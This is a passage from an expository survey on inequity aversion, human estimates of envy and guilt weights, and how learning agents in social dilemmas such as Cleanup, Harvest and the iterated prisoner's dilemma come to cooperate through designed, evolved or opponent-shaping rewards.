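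They estimated each person's α from the lowest offer out of £20 that the person would accept. To estimate β, they asked each person to choose between keeping all £20 and an equal split of £x each, for every whole number x from 0 to 20. A person who starts choosing the equal split at about £12 each has a β of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4, because they give up £8 to remove a gap of £20.

The distribution of α (envy) closely matched Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 distribution. The distribution of β (guilt) differed (p = 0.014), with 56% of people above 0.5, compared with 40% in 1999. Envy and guilt were also unrelated across individuals (a correlation of −0.03), and 23 of the 61 people had more guilt than envy, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

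Blanco and colleagues then used these numbers to predict what the same people would do in the other games. In the public goods game, every £1 in the pot paid £0.70 to each of two players, so anyone with a β below 0.3 should contribute nothing. The prediction was close for the group as a whole, since 20 people had a β below 0.3 and 17 contributed nothing, but it was often wrong about individuals. Of those 20 people, 13 contributed, and 10 of the other 41 contributed nothing.

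Ultimatum offers showed the same pattern: the model predicted the behavior of the group as a whole well, but that of individuals badly. Thirty-three people had enough guilt that the model predicted they would offer half, and 29 people did offer half, but only 18 people were in both groups. Each person played each game only once, so random errors may have hidden some real consistency in individuals' choices.

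The designer of a learning agent gives it a fixed α and β that shape its rewards in every situation. But Blanco and colleagues' data suggest that people may not have fixed values for these weights, and that the inequity-aversion function captures different motives in different games.

### How widely the estimates vary

*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles, most of them on college students. The mean α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The mean β was 0.331, with a 95% interval of 0.266 to 0.396. Correcting for possible publication bias changes the mean α to about 0.34 and the mean β to about 0.40. On average, then, people appear to dislike inequality both when they have less than others and when they have more.

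The estimates vary widely around these averages. Of the 145 estimates of α, 57 were zero or negative, and a negative α means that people are glad to see someone else ahead. The median α was only 0.12. Of the 144 estimates of β, 21 were zero or negative, which suggests that some people like being ahead. Random sampling error explains almost none of the variation. About 58% of the variation in α lies between studies and 42% between estimates from the same study.

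Much of the spread in estimates depends on the task people were given. In games where another player's choices also affect the payoffs, the average α was 0.63 and the average β 0.11. When people chose between ways of dividing money, α was 0.12 and β 0.31. Nunnari and Pozzi suggest that in games, α also reflects a wish to reciprocate others' behavior, and that players tend to see one another as opponents. Guilt (β) was stronger in southern Europe, at about 0.48, than in northern Europe or the United States, at about 0.28.

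A designer who wants human weights for Cleanup would therefore first have to decide which human situation it resembles. Cleanup has other players, which suggests using the higher α and the lower β, but guilt, the term that β weights, was the one that worked in Cleanup.

### Comparing people with the agents

Because of smoothing, the agents' weights are not on the same scale as the human ones. With the illustrative decay factor used earlier (0.975), a steady gap counts 40 times over, which gives the last row of the table:

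| | α (envy) | β (guilt) | α divided by β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean of Fehr and Schmidt's types | 0.85 | 0.315 | 2.7 |
| Blanco and colleagues, mean | 1.18 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi, pooled mean | 0.467 | 0.331 | 1.4 |
| Hughes and colleagues, as published | 5 | 0.05 | 100 |
| The same weights converted to a steady gap | 200 | 2 | 100 |

The published β looks much too low for a human, but much too high after conversion. Discounting lowers the converted values somewhat, but they still look much too high.

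The ratio in the last column does not depend on the scale, because smoothing enlarges the gaps behind both penalties by the same factor. A decay factor of about 0.85 would turn a β of 0.05 into the human average of 0.33. But the same factor would turn an α of 5 into 33, about 70 times the human average. No decay factor makes both weights human. (Hughes and colleagues tested envy and guilt in separate groups, so the ratio compares two kinds of agent and does not describe the character of one.)

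Under the short-term condition discussed earlier, guilt alone can hold an agent back only if its effective weight is above 1, and the highest of the 144 human estimates of β is 0.97. Guilt at human levels might still be enough in Cleanup, where cleaners eat some of the apples they make possible, but Hughes and colleagues did not test this. They took the idea that people differ and the form of the function from the human literature, but chose the strengths through their own parameter sweep.

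### Was the economic model fitted or tested?

Economists had already argued over a similar problem in the original theory. Shaked (2005), in a pamphlet titled *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion*, accused Fehr and Schmidt of overstating how well they had tested their model. He later published a revised critique with Ken Binmore. Fehr and Schmidt (2009) answered it in *On Inequity Aversion*, which appeared in a journal in 2010.

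Shaked's main complaint was that the ultimatum data are consistent with many distributions of α and β, so Fehr and Schmidt could pick a convenient one. A proposer who offers half reveals only that their β is at least 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt chose 0.6, and Shaked showed that this choice affected one of their predictions.

In this game, one proposer makes an offer to five responders, and one of those who accept shares the money. About 80% of cases in the experiment ended close to the competitive outcome, in which the proposer keeps almost everything. The model predicts that outcome if at least one responder is selfish and the proposer's β is below 5/6. If 30% of people are selfish, the chance of at least one among five responders is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, close to the observed figure. Setting the highest β at 0.6 lets every proposer meet the condition on β. Setting it at 0.84 would fit the ultimatum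 data equally well, but 40% of proposers would then fail the condition, and the prediction would drop to 50%. Shaked concluded that the experiment had helped to choose the parameters and so could not also confirm them.

Fehr and Schmidt reply that they never claimed to have found the only possible distribution. They wrote in 1999 that they chose it because it was consistent with the evidence, and they do not mind critics calling the exercise a "parameterization". They also note that Binmore and Shaked now accept that inequity aversion predicts no worse than pure selfishness in the game with five responders.

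That concession does not resolve the complaint about 0.6, and it means the game cannot distinguish the two theories. Later data are more favorable to Fehr and Schmidt. Only 7 of the 61 people in Blanco and colleagues' study had a β above 0.83. Using that share in the calculation gives a prediction of about 74%, much closer to the 80% than Shaked's alternative.

Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had changed how they described the test. In 1999 they called it "rather crude", but in a later survey they wrote that the model gave "quantitatively accurate predictions" across many games. They replied that much of this debate is about semantics, and that "calibration" is a cautious word that nobody in economics takes to mean a unique set of parameters. They defended the modest 1999 wording but did not explain the stronger wording that followed.

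In the public goods game with punishment, the closest of these games to Harvest with its fining beam, people contribute more when they stay with the same partners than when they keep meeting strangers. Binmore and Shaked also objected that Fehr and Schmidt had compared their model only with the higher contributions. Fehr and Schmidt reply that the model is also consistent with lower contributions, because it allows any level from nothing to everything once a group contains enough people willing to cooperate and punish.

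This reply weakens the model as an explanation. Binmore and Shaked prefer to explain behavior by social norms that people bring into the laboratory, and they think the way a game is presented triggers one of these norms. Fehr and Schmidt object that such an account can explain any result after the fact unless it lists the norms and gives a rule for which one applies. That is a good objection, but it also applies to their own theory in the punishment game, where the theory rules out hardly any level of cooperation.

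Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the distribution "when new data needs to be accommodated". In three later papers on employment contracts, Fehr and Schmidt had replaced their four types with two, in which 60% of people were selfish and 40% had an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. They reply that they used the same two types in all three papers, and that someone who wanted to fit the data would have used a different set for each. They made the change to simplify the calculations, which took up 10 to 20 pages per paper even with two types. But it doubled the share of selfish people, and Binmore and Shaked were right that the later papers did not use the original model unchanged.

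The last criticism was that the contract experiments refute the model even with the new types, because the share of subjects who equalized payoffs often differed from 40%. Fehr and Schmidt answer that, by such a strict standard, one unusual subject would refute any theory of social behavior, and they compare averages instead. In one of the three experiments, the model predicted an average wage of 15.0, an average effort of 5.4 and an average bonus of 6.2. The observed averages were 15.0, 5.2 and 10.4.

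They also point to a prediction that doesn't depend on the parameters. Whatever the mix of selfish and fair people, the model implies that employers do better by promising a voluntary bonus, paid after the work, than by paying a generous wage in advance. Consistent with this, employers in the experiment offered the bonus contract 87.8% of the time.

The experiments with learning agents make no prediction that holds for every distribution of parameters, which would be the best defense against the charge that the parameters were fitted to the data. Fehr and Schmidt took their parameters from one game and applied them, however loosely, to four others. Hughes and colleagues chose the weights that gave their strongest results. Shaked's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the experiments with agents than to Fehr and Schmidt's theory, its original target.

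Designers could borrow Fehr and Schmidt's broader defence that a simplified model can still help researchers understand a general pattern. But Fehr and Schmidt do not regard the contract results as evidence that inequity aversion exists as a motive. Designers who use this defence can no longer claim that the weights are measured facts about people.

### Taking a guilt weight from human data

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to choose the weights from human data instead of a parameter sweep. They used a public dataset on 40 people who made choices in a brain scanner. On each trial, a person chose between a guaranteed payoff and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Sometimes the choice affected only that person, sometimes it affected a partner as well, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials, people rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

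Mehta and Shah defined guilt as the extra drop in a person's happiness after their partner had a bad outcome, when the person rather than the partner had made the choice. Using a regression, they estimated this drop at 1.118 points. They calculated it only from the choices, outcomes and happiness ratings, not the brain images, although their title describes the reward as "neurally grounded".

They then trained pairs of agents on a similar lottery game with 20 rounds per episode. The agents took turns to decide for both. If the deciding agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the decider lost w times the shortfall. Mehta and Shah compared four weights:

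| Weight w | Safe choices | Total payoff | Gap between the two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (selfish) | 10.1% | 22.7 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 20.4 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 39.8% | 20.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 (from human data) | 45.9% | 18.4 | 1.55 |
| People in the scanner study | 48.4% | | |

The agents with the human weight came closest to people. However, the standard error of that weight is 7.39, more than six times the weight, so the data are consistent with anything from about −13 to 16. The p-value was 0.44, so there is almost no evidence that the effect exists. Mehta and Shah acknowledge this and treat the weight as a starting assumption about the size of the penalty.

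The units are a more basic problem. The regression measures guilt in points of happiness per bad outcome, but the agents' reward multiplies the same number by a payoff shortfall. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same feelings would have given a weight of 0.11. Judging by the table, agents with that weight would have chosen the safe option between 10% and 15% of the time. The close match at 1.118 therefore depends partly on the scanner study's rating scale.

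Mehta and Shah also trained each kind of agent with only one random seed, so another seed might shrink or reverse the 6-percentage-point difference between w = 1 and w = 1.118. They compared agents and people only on the overall share of safe choices, so the agents could match that figure while choosing the safe option on different lotteries than people did. The game is also very simple, with two actions, no shared resource and no delayed damage.

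Mehta and Shah's method has a clear advantage over the sweeps because they chose the learning settings, such as the learning rate, using selfish agents and kept them for the other agents, and because they judged the results against human data instead of the group's return. If the weight were in the right units and estimated precisely enough, the same approach could test whether a human level of guilt is enough to keep a river clean.

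### What people do and what agents should do

Even if researchers measured the weights precisely, they would learn how people behave and still have to decide how an agent ought to behave. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 30% of people do not mind inequality at all, so a random group of five includes at least one such person 83% of the time. Hughes and colleagues found that their guilty agents cooperated only when the whole population was guilty, so a population that accurately copied human variety would probably often fail in Cleanup.

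A scientist modeling people would treat that failure as a finding, which raising the weights until the group succeeds would spoil, while an engineer who wants agents to look after a shared resource would have a reason to raise them. The engineer's weights don't have to match people's, but the engineer does need to argue that the resulting behavior is good. Mehta and Shah's results show that the two aims can conflict. The agents most like people had a smaller gap between partners but earned the lowest total payoff, about 19% less than the selfish ones. A designer has to judge whether the smaller gap justifies the lower payoff, and can't do so from the scanner data.

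Designers already choose which human traits to copy. McKee and colleagues limited their agents to target angles between 0° and 90°, which leaves out competitive people, who would give up some of their own reward to widen their lead. They say they chose this range because it is closest to earlier work on sharing rewards, but most people would also find it morally sensible. Whether to copy envy is harder to decide. It is about as well documented in people as guilt, and it protected the orchard in Harvest, but an envious agent has as much reason to fine a neighbor who was lucky as one who was greedy.

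## Evolving the reward instead of writing it

A designer can define success and let selection choose the fairness term. Agents with different rewards learn and act, and the rewards of successful agents spread through the population. Animals acquired their motives in a similar way. According to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), reward in biology ultimately comes from evolution, while in artificial intelligence an engineer supplies it.

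### A reward for something that has no value

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalize this idea in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by distinguishing between the reward, which the agent learns from, and fitness, a score computed from the agent's whole life. The optimal reward for a given learner and range of environments is the one that leads to the highest average fitness, and it need not resemble fitness.

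Their first experiment shows how much the two can differ. A simulated creature lives for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops its hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but the creature cannot eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

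The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, so it penalized thirst by 0.04. Every reward that beat the best one that ignored thirst also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the creature was seldom thirsty but had lower fitness.

A dislike of unequal outcomes might arise in the same way where only apples count, if it led agents to keep the apples growing. But the creature in that example was alone, and in a group of five, a reward that sends one agent to clean the river can raise the fitness of the other four while lowering that agent's own. Selection on individual fitness then removes the reward.

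### A small network in place of a formula

Wang and colleagues took the idea to Cleanup and Harvest. They replaced the inequity-aversion formula with a very small neural network inside each agent. Its inputs are the smoothed rewards of all five players, with the agent's own always in first place. Its output is the intrinsic reward:

u = v₁ · max(w₁·f + b₁, 0) + v₂ · max(w₂·f + b₂, 0)

Here f is the list of five smoothed rewards. Each of the two units multiplies them by its own five weights w, adds the results and its own constant b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights v₁ and v₂ then combine the two outputs. This gives 14 parameters, compared with two in the earlier formula, α and β.

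Within an agent's life, its policy learns to maximise apples, minus fines, plus u, while the 14 numbers stay fixed. A genetic algorithm changes the numbers more slowly. The population has 50 agents, five of which play in each episode, and 500 episodes run at once. An agent's fitness is a running average of its episode returns, counting only material payoffs. After a trial period of 4 million steps, the algorithm can replace a low-fitness agent with a copy of a better one. The copy inherits what its parent has learned, along with the parent's numbers after small random changes.

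Wang and colleagues compared three ways of running the selection:

- In the individual arrangement, each agent has its own reward network. Random draws decide who plays with whom, and a network's fitness is the return of the agent that carries it.
- In the sorted arrangement, each agent again has its own network, but the program ranks agents by recent cooperativeness and puts agents of similar rank together.
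- In the shared arrangement, the draws are random, but all five players in an episode use the same reward network. The networks form a separate population, and the fitness of each is the total return of the five players who used it. Policies still succeed or fail by their own agent's return.

They also ran two controls without a reward network and used Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents as a benchmark. The text gives exact figures only for the baseline.

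| Matching | Reward network | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | none (baseline) | 0 | 400 |
| Random | one per agent | no better than baseline | moderately better |
| Sorted | none | same as baseline | same as baseline |
| Sorted | one per agent | very high | very high |
| Random | shared, selected on group return | as good as sorted agents with networks and as the benchmark | the same |

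The baseline figure of 400 in Harvest is what the group gets when everyone picks apples as fast as possible and the orchard collapses.

Evolutionary theory predicts the failure of the individual arrangement. An agent whose reward network leads it to clean spends less time collecting apples, so it has lower fitness than the agents that benefit from its cleaning, and their networks take over. Sorting removes this disadvantage by matching cleaners with other cleaners. It had no effect without a reward network, probably because each policy kept learning from its own apples and drifted back to collecting them.

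A variant whose networks compared expected future rewards instead of recent ones performed worse and was less stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the networks were not useful until the agents had learned to estimate those future rewards well.

### What the evolved networks reward

Wang and colleagues compare the weights v₁ and v₂ to the two inequity-aversion weights, but the evolved networks do not seem to measure inequality. To compute envy or guilt, an agent has to subtract its own reward from another's, or the reverse. The input weights w took arbitrary positive values, so a unit can only add up how much the group has been eating.

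In Cleanup, one of the two output weights shrank to almost zero, so the reward depended almost entirely on a single unit. Wang and colleagues conclude that it was enough for an agent to find other agents' rewards rewarding. The evolved reward is therefore closer to the weighted sum of social value orientation than to inequity aversion.

In Harvest, both output weights became large, with opposite signs. Wang and colleagues think the game needed a more complex reward to keep the other agents from overpicking. The formula allows such a reward. With invented numbers, the network could add 0.2 for each point of recent eating and subtract 0.5 for each point above 30. This would reward the group for eating up to that rate and penalise it for eating beyond it. Such a term protects an orchard without comparing agents with one another.

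The payoffs in Harvest were nevertheless very equal. In Cleanup, equality was lower and less stable even when the group did well, as one would expect if some agents clean and others eat.

Evolved social rewards need not involve sharing. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey inherit reward weights that change over generations, including weights for other prey and for predators. Two lineages with different weights came to coexist. One kept larger groups, and the other turned away more strongly from predators.

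### Where the group's interest enters

In the shared arrangement, no agent receives the joint reward that Hughes and colleagues had ruled out, but the group's total reward still determines which reward networks survive.

Wang and colleagues describe the arrangement as loosely inspired by multi-level selection, the theory that selection works within and between groups at the same time. Selfish members do better than generous ones within a group, but groups with many generous members do better than other groups. Altruism spreads if the second effect is stronger. The shared arrangement removes the first effect for the reward networks, because all five players carry the same network and a selfish one can never exploit a generous one in the same episode. The design therefore doesn't test which effect is stronger.

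Sharing the network, which assumes that everyone in a group has the same motives, may matter more than choosing group return as its fitness. If five players carry the same network, their average individual return is a fifth of the group's total, so both measures rank networks in the same order.

Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing the shared network to a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that hold it prosper, whatever happens to particular members. The comparison describes some human institutions reasonably well, but it leaves out people who grow up with a norm and ignore it. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their model is not a standard case of multi-level selection, since the policies keep switching from one network to another.

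The sorted arrangement keeps individual fitness but relies on a cooperativeness score the researchers defined. In Cleanup, the score was the number of steps an agent spent cleaning in its last episode. In Harvest, it was how far the agent's return fell below the group's average, so a clumsy picker, or one that others had fined heavily, would also rank as cooperative. Wang and colleagues developed the shared arrangement because such honest signals of cooperativeness are not normally available.

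The success measure can determine which social preference is selected. Mohamed and colleagues tuned their learners once for collective return and once for Nash welfare, which multiplies the agents' payoffs instead of adding them and so drops sharply if any agent gets almost nothing. For every group size, tuning for collective return selected agents that saw the others' true rewards, and these agents had a Nash welfare near the bottom of the range. Tuning for Nash welfare selected agents that judged the others' situation by their own experience. An evolutionary algorithm would presumably also arrive at different preferences depending on which of the two measures it used as fitness.

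People can also act as the selection rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a lineage of copies of one AI agent, in which human rewards decide which copies persist. All copies face the same judgment at once, so a lineage dies out if every copy chooses the unrewarded action. Suppose, to use our own numbers, that people reward an action 70% of the time and its alternative 30% of the time, and a fraction f of the copies takes the action. Long-run growth then depends on 0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.7. The lineage that lasts therefore takes each action as often as people reward it, and so gets its values from them.

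### When selection on individual payoffs favors fairness

Economists have studied the harder case, in which the spread of a person's preferences depends only on their own material payoff. Güth and Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, their actions determine their material payoffs, and the payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Wang and colleagues' two-timescale method follows the same scheme, with learning in place of rational choice.

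The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows when such preferences can survive. Suppose some people feel guilt, with β = 0.5, but no envy, so as before they cooperate only if they are more than 67% sure the other person will. The rest are selfish and always defect.

First suppose that everyone can see what the other person is like. Two guilty people can trust each other and earn 3 each. A guilty person who meets a selfish one defects, and both earn 1. Now suppose that preferences are hidden and people meet at random. The average material payoffs are:

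| Situation | Guilty person | Selfish person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible preferences, 10% guilty | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Hidden preferences, 80% guilty | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| Hidden preferences, 50% guilty | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When preferences are visible, guilt-prone people earn more than selfish people, however rare guilt is. When preferences are hidden and guilt-prone people are common enough to cooperate, selfish people exploit them and multiply. Once the guilt-prone share falls below two thirds, guilt-prone people stop cooperating and the two types earn the same, which lets guilt persist, but only because it no longer affects behavior.

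Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that this contrast is general. According to the summary in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023), only efficient outcomes can survive if everyone sees everyone's preferences, and self-interested behavior is robust if nobody does. Dekel and colleagues also found that even rare observations of another player's true preferences can destabilize selfish behavior. Pardo (2017) replied in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that the effect depends on how much each observation reveals. If the signal is almost uninformative, behavior that is strictly best for each player stays stable, however often players receive the signal.

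*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) uses the same approach for a population in which the share of conditional cooperators changes with their material payoffs. It concludes that moral AI creates selection pressure against the preferences that make it valuable. The model doesn't specify which equilibrium people settle on, so the direction of evolution is undetermined where different equilibria favor different types. The table above has the same gap, since two guilty people who distrust each other also defect.

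### Meeting one's own kind

Hidden preferences can still survive if people tend to meet others like themselves. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, measure this tendency with an index σ, the probability that a person with a rare preference meets someone who shares it minus the probability that anyone else meets such a person. With random matching, σ is 0, and if each type meets only itself, σ is 1. If siblings each copy the preferences of one parent, chosen at random, they copy the same parent half the time, so σ is 0.5.

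Alger and Weibull place almost no restriction on which preferences can appear. One family of preferences stands out as stable:

utility = (1 − κ) · π(x, y) + κ · π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from doing x when the other person does y, and π(x, x) is the payoff if both did x. The person puts weight κ on doing what would be best if everyone did the same, which Alger and Weibull connect to Kant's categorical imperative. Their main result is that the stable weight equals the index of matching, κ = σ.

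In the same prisoner's dilemma, the stable type cooperates with probability (4σ − 1)/(1 + σ) when σ lies between 1/4 and 2/3. Below that range it always defects, and above it always cooperates:

| σ | How often the stable type cooperates | Average material payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random matching) | never | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | never | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (siblings) | 67% | 2.56 |
| 0.67 or more | always | 3.00 |

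The intuition comes from asking whether a rare type that behaves differently could do better. Under random matching (σ = 0), a rare defector among cooperators earns 5 almost every time. If σ is high, it keeps meeting other defectors and earns 1. Selfish preferences are therefore stable under random matching, but at any σ above 0 they are vulnerable in many games where one person's payoff depends on what the other does.

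This morality includes no concern for fairness, since the formula never compares the two people's payoffs. An inequity-averse type that settles on a single behavior can be stable only if it behaves as the Kantian type would. Under random matching, that means defecting.

The index also explains the pattern in Wang and colleagues' results. Random matching with individual networks corresponds to a σ of about 0, sorting raises it, and in the shared arrangement each reward network is matched only with itself, so σ is 1. The theory covers pairs of people who play one game rationally, so it can't predict how five learners behave over a thousand steps, but it correctly predicts the order of the results. In human societies, family and neighborhood supply some of this matching. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that such patterns of interaction emerge naturally among animals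 and people but are absent in artificial multi-agent systems. Designers therefore have to add them.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) builds relatedness into the reward. Each agent has a genotype, a short string of ones and zeros, and receives its own reward plus the other agent's reward multiplied by the share of the string they have in common. Two agents with the strings 1111 and 1110 share three quarters. In our prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 3 + 0.75 × 3 = 5.25 to each of them, while exploiting a cooperator is worth 5. Cooperating with a defector is worth 3.75 and mutual defection 1.75, so cooperating is better whatever the other agent does.

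Greed disappears when two agents share at least two thirds of the genotype string, and fear disappears when they share at least a quarter. These thresholds match those in Alger and Weibull's example and correspond to the angles of 34° and 14° at which the weighted sum of social value orientation removed greed and fear. Relatedness can therefore provide a principled way to choose the angle. Although evolution inspired this reward, the designers wrote the rule and assigned the genotypes.

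### Choosing partners

People also choose whom they deal with. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Wang and Wu let any two people leave their partners and pair up if both gain. Purely selfish people can lose out in this setting because they may get stuck in inefficient outcomes, and so can people who care only about the joint total, because they accept bad shares of it.

Any fixed mixture of the two motives also fails in some game. This includes the weighted sum used in social value orientation, because for a pair every angle between 0° and 45° is such a mixture. Ranking the two motives does succeed. One successful type puts the largest joint payoff first and only then wants as much of it as possible for itself. Someone of this type who gets too little can leave, find another of the same type and split the largest total equally, drawing lots for the better role if necessary. Such people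 therefore end up with an equal division even though they don't value equality.

This breaks down when types are hidden, because someone who leaves a bad match can't be sure who will accept the offer of a new one. The type that survives in both cases is parochial. Its members get no satisfaction from dealing with other types, and among themselves they maximise the joint payoff. Wang and Wu describe this as selfishness at the level of the group. Selection on individual payoffs can lead to generous behavior, but in this model only toward members of the same type.

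### Luck and the ultimatum game

Sánchez and Cuesta, in *Altruism may arise from individual selection*, argue that individual selection can produce something close to envy when partners are random and there are no reputations. Their simulated people play the ultimatum game for 100 units. Each person rejects offers below a personal threshold and offers others exactly that amount. After a set number of games, the program removes the poorest player and adds a copy of the richest one, and the copy's threshold may change by 1.

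In a population of 1,000 that started by accepting any offer, with one replacement every 10,000 games, acceptance thresholds rose and usually settled between 40 and 50. Under standard theory, players who reject low offers should die out, because rejecting costs them money. Sánchez and Cuesta attribute the difference to luck. When there are few games between replacements, some players have played more often than others, and a rare rejecter who has had a few good turns as proposer can survive long enough to multiply.

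*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) contains a similar trade-off. It simulates users who choose and prompt AI assistants and copy more successful users. If the simulation averages each assistant's results over only a few groups, an assistant can score well because it happened to be grouped with cooperators, so selection can act on differences between groups. Averaging over many groups removes this luck and favors strategies that do well against arbitrary opponents.

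The ultimatum simulation also assumes that people offer what they themselves would accept. Sánchez and Cuesta tested this by giving each player independent numbers for offering and accepting. Their populations kept fluctuating and did not return to pure selfishness. Page and Nowak had earlier studied a version without luck, where everyone plays everyone before anyone reproduces. Their players evolved to demand and offer half when a single number set both, but became almost perfectly selfish when the two numbers were separate. The fairness in that version therefore came from linking the two numbers.

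## Cooperation among agents with no fairness term

Agents have also learned to cooperate without a designed or evolved fairness term, from rewards that never compare one agent's payoff with another's. Some learn from material payoffs alone. Others also get an intrinsic reward, such as for matching another agent's behavior or for punishing the agents that the group punishes. Most of this work dates from 2017 to 2022, with a little from 2024. The newest experiment, from February 2026, extends one of the older methods.

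### Shaping how a partner learns

When the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, each can make its next move depend on the other's last one. Two tit-for-tat players, who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move, can cooperate indefinitely, and neither gains by starting to defect. Two players who always defect also have no reason to change. The repeated game therefore allows cooperation, but ordinary learners usually end up defecting.

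*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called LOLA to change this. In its version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator it exploits gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own reward by 1 in the current round, and a partner's cooperation raises it by 2. Suppose that cooperating now raises the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round by s. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.96, we calculate that cooperating increases a selfish player's total reward if 0.96 × 2s is more than 1, which requires s to be above about 0.52. A player who reciprocates often enough therefore makes cooperation the selfish choice for its partner.

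An ordinary learner, which Foerster and colleagues call naive, has no reason to become such a player because it treats its partner's policy as fixed. At each update it adjusts its own policy parameters θ₁ to raise its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ are the partner's parameters. A LOLA agent raises this quantity instead:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the learning step the partner would take next to raise its own return V₂, and η is the size of that step. What the partner learns depends on how the agent treats it, so Δθ₂ depends on θ₁. If reciprocating cooperation pushes the partner's next step towards cooperating more, it also raises the agent's own return, so the agent learns to reciprocate.

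Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents acted as tit-for-tat prescribes with a probability of 81.0%, against 20.8% for naive pairs. They averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while the naive pairs averaged −1.98. Foerster and colleagues also mixed the two kinds in a separate experiment:

| Pair | First agent's payoff per round | Second agent's payoff per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
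| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method its partner uses, so a selfish agent would adopt it. The outcome is less fair when only one agent uses LOLA (middle row). Both agents gain compared with the naive pair, but the LOLA agent gains more because it steers a partner that can't steer back. Two LOLA agents split the payoffs evenly because the game is symmetric and they are equally good at steering each other.

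LOLA relies on an agent knowing its partner's parameters, learning rule and step size, which it would not normally know. In Coins, where the partner loses 2 points when an agent takes a coin of the partner's color, about 80% of the coins taken by LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters were their own color. When the agents had to estimate the parameters from behavior, the share fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin they can.

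The assumed learning rule is also wrong whenever both agents use the method, since each models the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape its partner without having to adapt to the partner's shaping. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later methods that tried to fix this or make training more stable.

### Working out who the partner is

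*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the partner's learning rule. Its agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of a game as it unfolds. Their weights stay fixed during a game, but their behavior can adapt to what has happened so far, which researchers call in-context learning.

Two agents play 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with 2 added to every payoff so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. In half of its training games, an agent faces another learner. In the other half, it faces an opponent that never learns and has five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent has to infer from play which opponent it faces.

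Weis and colleagues trained agents on a mixture that included random opponents, and the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms they tried. The agents defected when the researchers removed the random opponents, or kept them but told each agent whom it was facing.

Weis and colleagues explain this with a mechanism that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025, and they reproduced it step by step. They first trained an agent only against the random opponents, and it learned to recognise an opponent's strategy within a game and play the best reply. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, a way of playing that makes cooperation the other side's best reply while the extorter itself cooperates less. With one of the two algorithms, the extorter earned about 1.25 per round, more than it would have earned from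 mutual cooperation. By our calculation, its opponent could have earned at most 0.5.

Finally, Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both moved towards full cooperation. This result was stable with the algorithm they had designed for the purpose, but with the standard algorithm some pairs later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

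These agents cooperate because neither can successfully exploit the other. The split is even because they have equal bargaining strength, and the same skill produces a very uneven split when the partner is weaker. The experiment does not show a norm either, since each pair settles its own terms.

The method needs less from its designers than LOLA does, but they still choose a varied pool of opponents and withhold the opponents' identities. Cooperation disappeared when they changed either choice. For the standard algorithm, they also searched over learning settings and reported the best-performing ones. Weis and colleagues argue that the method could carry over to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI assistants, because these already adapt in context and train on varied data. This remains a conjecture, since their evidence comes from small networks in a game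 with two players and two moves. The language models in *OpenSocialJax* exhausted their orchard, although that study prompted its models and did not train them in this way.

### Answering in kind

Tit-for-tat needs moves labelled "cooperate" and "defect", which grid worlds lack. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) adapts it to such games. The agent first learns two complete policies, one by training both players on the sum of their payoffs and the other by training each player on its own payoff.

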